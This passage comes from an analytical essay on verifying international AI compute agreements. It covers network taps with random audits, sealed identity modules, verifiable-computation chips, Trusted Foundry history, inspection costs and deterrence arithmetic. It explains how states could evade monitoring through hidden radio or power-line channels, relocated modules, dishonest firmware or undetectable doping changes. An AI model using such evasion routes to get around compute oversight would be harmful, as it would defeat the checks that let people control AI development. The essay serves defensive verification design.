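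The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the whole circuit. A chip this simple has little room for hidden functions. Its age also helps, because nobody in the 1970s would have planted a backdoor to use against a warhead detector that did not yet exist.

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype from an Apple IIe made in the early 1980s. They added two circuit cards, one to power a radiation detector and the other to digitise its signals. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the counts with a template recorded from a genuine item:

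χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in group i, and Tᵢ is the number in the template. A large total means the two items differ. In the test, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby represented a fake. After 150 measurements of each, the two sets of χ² values were clearly separate.

These were small laboratory sources, and nobody has tried the machine on a warhead. The added cards contain newer parts, which would also need checking. Companies still make the 6502, so a cheat could manufacture an altered one and pass it off as old. Kütt and Glaser suggest guarding against this with X-ray microscopy or proof of a chip's age.

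The 6502 is too slow to monitor an AI data centre. It runs at about a million cycles a second, and a 400-gigabit network cable can carry 50,000 bytes during one cycle. Monitoring AI work requires much faster chips, and no method yet exists for showing two rivals that a fast chip does only what it is supposed to do.

### Each side relies on its own chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends largely giving up the search for fast chips that both states trust. Each state would rely only on chips made at home, and simple optical parts would let them compare results. The system would work roughly as follows:

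1. Inspectors enclose a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, so that all data enters or leaves through monitored cables, much as missile inspectors watched a plant's gates.
2. A tap made by the inspecting side computes hashes of the traffic on each cable. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. An optical splitter, made of fused glass fibres, gives the inspected state a copy of whatever the tap sends. The state recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
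4. The inspected state's own equipment receives the hashes and sends them on, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the inspecting side's device confirm that the hashes have not changed.
5. Later, the inspecting side chooses some hashes at random. The inspected state must supply the original data to an isolated room in its data centre, where at least three computers repeat the work. Each state trusts one of them and a third party trusts another. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

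The accelerators' identity keys matter much less in this arrangement because inspectors know which machines are at the end of a guarded cable. A copied key would not help the state hide what those machines are doing. Cankaya keeps hardware keys and seals only as extra protection.

The computers in the isolated room also need fast accelerators, which may be rigged to give false results. Cankaya would pair each accelerator with a small trusted computer that withholds the claimed answer from it. The accelerator receives only the inputs, so it has to do the calculation to produce a matching result.

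Checking a random sample of the records keeps the work manageable. About 300 checks without a mismatch give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is.

But the samples cover only traffic that passed through a tap. A state could run banned work inside the enclosure and send the results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defences could realistically keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, but could not close them completely. At one kilobit per second, copying out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but a short answer from a banned model could still escape in seconds.

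The inspected state has even less margin for error. The isolated room contains its rival's programmable computers, which would handle the inspected state's model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits there could matter. The rival's computer could also leak one bit at a time by deliberately producing wrong results. The states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate and how to distinguish a fault from an attack.

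Cankaya hopes to build the system from existing parts within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the accelerators it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system yet. Engineers still have to build a fixed-circuitry version of the device that strips hidden messages from network traffic, and find a way to reproduce AI calculations exactly without slowing the data centre too much. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use because the machines exchange so much data that an enclosure may have to contain the entire cluster.

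The arrangement suits the United States and China, since both have foundries. A smaller state or an international body would have to adopt another country's chips as its own. The third computer has a similar problem, because it needs parts from a supply chain that neither rival controls.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Mathematical checks can verify an untrusted chip's answers without repeating all its work. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a system called Zebra for a government that orders a fast chip from an advanced foundry it does not trust. A slower chip from an older, trusted foundry checks each answer.

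The designers write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime number p. The fast chip returns its answer, and the slow chip then sends it random queries about the layers, working back from the output to the input. The slow chip has the input, so it can check the last reply itself. A wrong answer would pass only if the fast chip kept its false replies consistent while sending each one before receiving the next query.

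For d layers of G operations each, with |y| numbers in the output, the probability that a wrong answer survives is below

(log₂|y| + 5d log₂G) / p

rounding the first logarithm up to a whole number. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. It applies to any kind of Trojan, including a doping change that no microscope has found, because the slow chip checks the answer rather than the circuit.

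The fast chip has to do a great deal of extra work to produce proofs. In earlier proof systems, proving a computation took at least 100,000 times as much work as doing it. Zebra can still be worthwhile because old trusted chips are so inefficient. Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra, with a 7 nm chip as the untrusted one, against doing everything on a trusted 350 nm chip. Zebra did two to three times better on large number-theoretic transforms, which are related to the Fourier transform, and about twice as well on several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications run in parallel. It still needed orders of magnitude more resources than using the fast chip unchecked.

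Those results come from simulations and a cost model, and they leave out the work of preparing the precomputed data that Zebra's operator would need delivered regularly on a hard drive. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) presents a successor, Giraffe, and includes this preparation when evaluating it. Giraffe breaks even when the fast chip runs about 30 copies of the same computation on different inputs.

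Both systems handle long, regular arithmetic well, but handle comparisons, single-bit operations and memory look-ups badly. AI models consist mostly of multiplications and additions, but accelerators do these with rounded decimals, whereas the proof systems use exact arithmetic modulo a prime. Newer proof systems cover language models. Cankaya cites one, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that speed, 300 random checks would take one A100 about 67 hours, which is practical for occasional audits but not for every computation.

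These proofs also hide the model's weights, so they could eventually replace the isolated room and its rival computers. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they become more efficient and can reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

An agreement needs more than proof that an answer is correct. An accelerator could prove that it had done an hour of permitted computation and then work on a banned model for the rest of the day. The proof also does not identify the chip, since any machine with the right data could produce it.

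### A module sealed to each accelerator

The inspecting side could also make its own identity modules, small devices each with its own key, and seal one to each accelerator or server. The accelerator's foundry would then have no part in creating the identity.

The module only needs to sign an occasional reply, so it could be made with an old manufacturing process. The inspected state could then check it more easily, because microscopes can reveal altered cells and doping much more reliably on a small chip made this way than on an accelerator.

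A valid reply would show that one of the inspecting side's modules is switched on and connected. If the inspecting side timed the reply, it would also know roughly where the module is. The reply would not show whether the accelerator is still attached or what the accelerator is computing.

**Moving the module** is the most obvious way to cheat. The inspected state could detach 10,000 modules, attach them to cheap servers in the declared building and take the accelerators elsewhere. Seals make this harder, but inspectors need to know how the server is built to judge whether a seal can be defeated. The British hosts refused to give the Norwegian team that kind of detail. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices alone can stop a highly capable state, and would add cameras, sensors or guards. The state could also leave the module in place and send banned work to the accelerator through another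 cable.

A memory test would tie the module more closely to the accelerator. The module could fill the accelerator's memory with random data, then request pieces of it and time the responses. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. A module on a cheap server would therefore get late responses or none. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's across a network. The test would also interrupt the accelerator's normal work.

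The inspected state has good reason to fear the module, because it is a rival's device placed beside the state's most valuable models. The module might contain a hidden radio, infer secrets from the accelerator's power use, or damage the server on command. A module with access to the accelerator's memory would be even more dangerous.

Random selection could reduce this risk. Suppose the inspecting side delivers 1,100 modules and the inspected state picks 100 to take apart. If 3% of the modules contain something the laboratory can recognise, the state has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors should load the keys only into the remaining 1,000, so the state never opens a module with a live key.

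The state also learns from this procedure how the module works, including where it stores its key. A circuit simple enough for the state to inspect may be easier for it to attack later, once it has the modules. The state wants a design it can inspect, while the other side wants one the state can't break, and I know of no public design that settles how to balance these aims.

The inspecting state could forge its own module's replies. So, as with the two security dies, any report that either state might use as evidence should also carry a signature from a module that the inspected state made.

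### Accelerators already in service

Millions of accelerators were in use before any inspector could watch their enrollment. Examining them later cannot rule out that someone copied their factory keys, and replacing them all would be very expensive.

Kütt and Glaser's argument from age gives limited comfort about the H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, when its designers had little reason to plan for an AI treaty. But a weakness planted for ordinary spying could also help a state evade an agreement, and the designer can still change the firmware. The H100 also has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to map the chip as enthusiasts mapped the 6502.

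Inspectors could ask each accelerator to generate a new key, but they would be relying on the designer's firmware and the chip's own random number generator. Equipment outside the chip avoids both. Sealed modules and Cankaya's taps would deal with different problems:

| Problem with existing accelerators | Sealed modules | Taps and random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the factory key | Copy no longer useful | Copy no longer useful |
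| A registry entry has no chip | Exposed during installation | Exposed during installation |
| Dishonest firmware hides banned work | Not exposed | Exposed if an audit samples the work's traffic |
| The state moves an accelerator | Exposed if the seal or memory test works | Exposed if guards or cameras notice |
| The state never declared the accelerator | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Installing modules would be a large but manageable job. Four million accelerators would fill 500,000 servers at eight per server. If each server took ten minutes, 100 teams working eight hours a day would need about 104 days. Taps would require fewer installations, covering roughly 10,000 enclosures of 400 accelerators each. However, every enclosure would need lasting protection against hidden cables and radio signals.

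Among existing chips, undeclared accelerators are the hardest to deal with. Inspectors at a fab can count new wafers, but for older chips they would have to rely on sales and shipping records, which front companies may have falsified. If inspectors could watch all new production, this uncertainty would matter less each year as the older chips failed or became obsolete.

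## What would each arrangement cost, and who would accept it?

Counting accelerators and taking a few apart would cost little compared with the accelerators themselves. Leaving chips idle, replacing them early or building a factory for them would cost states far more.

### What the checks would cost

Baker and colleagues use a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100. Newer models may cost more, and most of the sums below would rise in proportion. At that price, a batch of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion. Opening 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an alteration present in 1% of the batch, and uses up about $9 million worth of chips. If the foundry altered every chip but the microscope detects only one alteration in ten, opening 29 chips, worth $870,000, gives the same chance of finding one. Finding an alteration present in one chip per thousand, again with a 95% chance, would take 2,995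 chips worth about $90 million.

The laboratory costs extra. If an hour on an electron microscope with an operator costs $200, the nine hours needed to photograph a root of trust the size of Caliptra would cost $1,800. If a search for doping changes needed 16 times as many pictures, the cost would rise to about $29,000, almost the price of the chip. At the same hourly rate, photographing the H100's whole processor would take 30,000 hours and cost $6 million.

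Using a different chip for each layer would be faster, but one complete set of pictures would consume up to $3 million worth of accelerators. Baker and colleagues also suggest saving time by scanning with many electron beams at once, and note that some mask-writing machines already have 260,000 beams.

Observers would cost little compared with the chips they watch being made. If a plant had about 60 observers, and each cost $400,000 a year in pay, housing, travel, interpreters and security, the total would be $24 million a year. Testers, cameras and seals worth $50 million, replaced every five years, would add $10 million a year. For a plant that makes only 100,000 accelerators a year, the combined $34 million comes to $340 per chip, or about 1% of its price. Both cost estimates are guesses, but even if the true costs were three times as high, they would be only about 3% of the price.

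Idle chips can cost more than the staff needed to enroll them. Forty staff for the ten weeks of late enrollment would cost roughly $3 million. An accelerator with a useful life of five years loses a sixtieth of its value each month, so delaying the whole batch by a month costs $50 million. If all the chips arrived on the first day, they would wait five weeks on average, which would cost about $60 million. Sending them in daily lots would avoid most of that cost.

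Holding the batch for a month while a laboratory examined the samples would also cost over five times as much as the 299 destroyed chips. The agreement could let the state use the batch in the meantime, but if the batch had been altered, the state could use it until the laboratory found the alteration.

Waiting for better hardware would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Replacing existing chips sooner would be expensive, though Baker and colleagues' figure of $120 billion for 4 million H100s overstates the loss on older chips. If those chips were two years into a five-year life, three fifths of their value, or $72 billion, would remain. But today's total stock is much larger than 4 million chips.

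Research funding has been far smaller than these sums. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the sealed security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose. Funders announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### What the Pentagon paid for a foundry it trusted

The US Defense Department has long paid extra for chips from suppliers it trusts. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codes and electronic intelligence, opened its own chip laboratory in 1990. The manufacturer National Semiconductor ran the laboratory. In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program and signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

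The Defense Department's contract with IBM was initially worth more than $600 million, or about $60 million a year, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *DOD, NSA Enter A New World Order*. IBM made small runs of specialised chips at plants in New York and Vermont. The department later accredited other suppliers, whose buildings and staff needed security clearances. There were 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM had the leading-edge processes the department needed, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015). An advisory board had warned the department about its chip supply a decade earlier, and GAO criticised the department for failing to develop an alternative.

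That October IBM announced that it was leaving chip manufacturing. It paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, according to Coleman's *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023). GlobalFoundries' main investor was an investment company owned by the United Arab Emirates. The purchase led to a national security review, and GlobalFoundries formed an American subsidiary that signed a special security agreement, according to the Potomac Institute. The Pentagon kept its trusted plants under a foreign owner.

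The programme did not keep up with newer processes. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from a defence industry association, put the programme's most advanced process at 32 nm, when commercial foundries already offered 14 nm. Its next most advanced supplier offered 90 nm. The Pentagon hoped to have leading-edge processes from several fabs by 2019, according to Merritt's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017). Instead, GlobalFoundries decided in 2018 to stop developing processes below 12 nm. The department accredited the company's 12 nm process in March 2023, and Coleman found no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

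The payments have continued. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists $33.3 million for Trusted Foundry for fiscal year 2013, $34.7 million for 2014 and a request for $27.2 million for 2015. These figures cover only one budget line and may leave out what individual weapons programmes paid for their chips. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and a first award of $17.3 million. In 2024 the department gave Intel $3 billion for a programme called Secure Enclave, to get the advanced chips that GlobalFoundries could not make.

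A government can easily afford tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Pentagon had trouble because it bought too few chips to influence what a foundry did next. Two states that sign an AI agreement would have more influence, because accelerators are among the most valuable products an advanced foundry can make. But they could lose some of that influence if the agreement sharply limited how many accelerators they bought.

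New domestic plants cost far more. By July 2025 the US Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in direct funding for 40 chip projects, and two of those companies another $5.5 billion in loans, according to GAO (2025). Governments subsidise fabs mainly for economic and military reasons, so only a small part of this funding would count as a cost of an agreement.

### Checking chips as well as plants

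Coleman, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts that compared the Trusted Foundry Program with a newer method, microelectronics quantifiable assurance. The panel described the older programme as "based on trusting humans". Staff with security clearances protect secret designs, but the programme relies on normal commercial practice to keep the circuit unaltered and does not verify that it has been. The newer method, which the panel described as based on "trusting data", uses data that a foundry already collects to look for signs of tampering, such as an unexpected delay that might have given someone time to alter a batch of wafers.

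In a pilot project, two design teams sent three chips to two foundries, which supplied the data the government requested. Most of the data already existed, but companies' reluctance to share trade secrets was a major barrier. In a project to build a chip for military GPS receivers, licensing disputes also kept important blocks out of the design files, so government experts could not fully rebuild and check the design. Getting access to a suitable process outside the trusted suppliers took that project more than two years.

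The panel rated mask making and wafer fabrication as the least risky stages for advanced chips, and design, packaging and testing as much riskier. It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip in a modern fab without detection. This is reassuring about a foundry in a third country where a few employees might be corrupt, but much less so about a fab whose own government orders the alteration. The engineers who would normally notice the change could be the ones making it, and they could also falsify the data.

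American policy now combines the two methods. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows programmes to use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or other approved methods, though they should still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can.

The NSA added detailed advice on custom chips in two reports dated 25 August 2026, which are on its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page. One describes threats in 18 categories, and the other is the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, explains that programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add checks on any step done elsewhere.

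This advice would be of limited use to someone inspecting accelerators. It mainly covers single-die packages and excludes firmware, but an accelerator combines processor dies with stacks of memory and depends on firmware that its designer can change.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Deterring a fraud can take much less than a 95% chance of finding it. The condition for a profitable fraud, (1 − p)G > pL, where G is the gain, L the loss and p the chance of exposure, assumes that exposure takes away the gain. If exposure comes too late for that, the state keeps G either way, and the fraud is unattractive when

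pL > G

so p has to exceed G/L.

A state might alter 1% of its 100,000 accelerators so that 1,000 of them can do banned work unnoticed. Those chips cost $30 million, and the banned work might be worth $300 million. If exposure would force the state to replace the whole batch for $3 billion, a detection probability just above 10% would be enough to deter it. Inspectors could reach that by opening 11 random chips, worth $330,000, provided the microscope can show the alteration. A 95% chance of detection would require opening 299 chips, worth $9 million.

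Ambiguous findings, such as a weak random number generator that could be a design mistake, weaken this deterrent. If there is only a one-in-four chance that other governments will believe the evidence and impose the penalty, p has to rise to 40%, which takes 51 samples. If the chance is one in twenty, the state would expect to lose only $150 million even if inspectors were certain to find the alteration. That is less than the $300 million the fraud would be worth, so opening more chips could not deter it.

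**A decisive gain** makes the condition impossible to meet. If the state expects the banned work to give it a lasting military advantage, G may be larger than any penalty others could impose. Since p cannot exceed 1, no inspection would then deter the state, and it might use its new advantage to resist the penalty. Inspectors would have to discover the fraud before the work was finished, so a laboratory result that arrived a year later would be of little use, however certain.

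Harsher penalties also cost honest states more when they are penalized by mistake. If an inspection system had a 1% chance each year of wrongly triggering the $3 billion penalty, an honest state would expect to lose $30 million a year, nearly as much as the observers would cost. It would have good reason to insist on a second sample and a laboratory of its own before anyone imposed a penalty.

### Three arrangements compared

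The table assumes 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Domestic production includes late enrollment and random samples. S marks a sourced entry, and E marks an estimate or judgement.

| | Domestic production | Third-country production | Joint observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and staff | $3 million for enrollment (E); large subsidies if the state needs new fabs (S: GAO) | A few million dollars a year for auditors and border checks (E) | $34 million a year for each plant (E) |
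| Chips destroyed | 11 to deter, 299 for 95% detection of changes to 1% of chips (E) | The same, for each plant that makes the design (E) | 5 to 29 for each set of masks, if observers seal the masks (E) |
| Delay | Ten weeks to enroll the batch (E) | Possibly years to move production (E) | Under a year to prepare for counting; one to three years for secure identities (S: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
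| Secrets exposed | Chip design, to reviewers (S: Baker and colleagues) | Chip design, to reviewers and a foreign foundry (E) | Also yields, production steps and customers' orders (E) |
| Dependence created | None on a foreign foundry (E) | On the foundry and the governments that can stop its exports (E) | On continued access to the plant (E) |
| Failures left open | Hidden chips, doping changes and flaws in the agreed design (E) | Doping changes, dishonest firmware and secret production at home (E) | Doping changes, design flaws and chips made before observers arrived (E) |
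| Inspected state's likely view | Favourable (E) | Depends on its access to foreign foundries (E) | Reluctant if the plant is its own (E) |
| Inspecting side's likely view | Doubtful (E) | Depends on who influences the foundry (E) | Favourable (E) |
| Foundry's likely view | Little objection (E) | Wants the orders but fears pressure from both sides (E) | Opposes sharing its data (S: Coleman, on American programmes) |

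The United States and China would probably rank these arrangements differently. Producing chips in a third country would change little for American designers, but leading Chinese designers would need an American licence to do it. After the H20 dispute and Crypto AG, China would also have reason to doubt any claim of neutrality.

Each government would also judge the arrangement as both inspector and inspected. China might like producing its own chips domestically but dislike having to trust chips from Arizona on the same terms. Joint observation has the opposite drawback, since each government would gain access to the other's plants but have to open its own.

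The choice of inspectors could make access easier to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state may trust a third party more than a rival not to steal information or damage equipment. A third-party body would take longer to set up, though, and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

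Foundries may be harder to persuade than governments. The Pentagon's accreditation programme required security clearances, which excluded most foreign fabs, and NDIA reports that its other conditions discouraged American ones too. According to Blessing, accredited companies could bid for government work but were not guaranteed any. An agreement could offer better terms, such as guaranteed orders or payment for lost production time.

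Coleman's panel also warned that controls relying on people would be expensive and add little value in a highly automated fab. That objection is fair when the customer already trusts the foundry's data, but rival states would want observers because they don't trust it. An observer who scans the wafers independently gives them a second count. The foundry would still object to what the observer learns. Governments could pay for the time an inspection takes, but they couldn't restore secrecy if a competitor learned the plant's yield or a production recipe.
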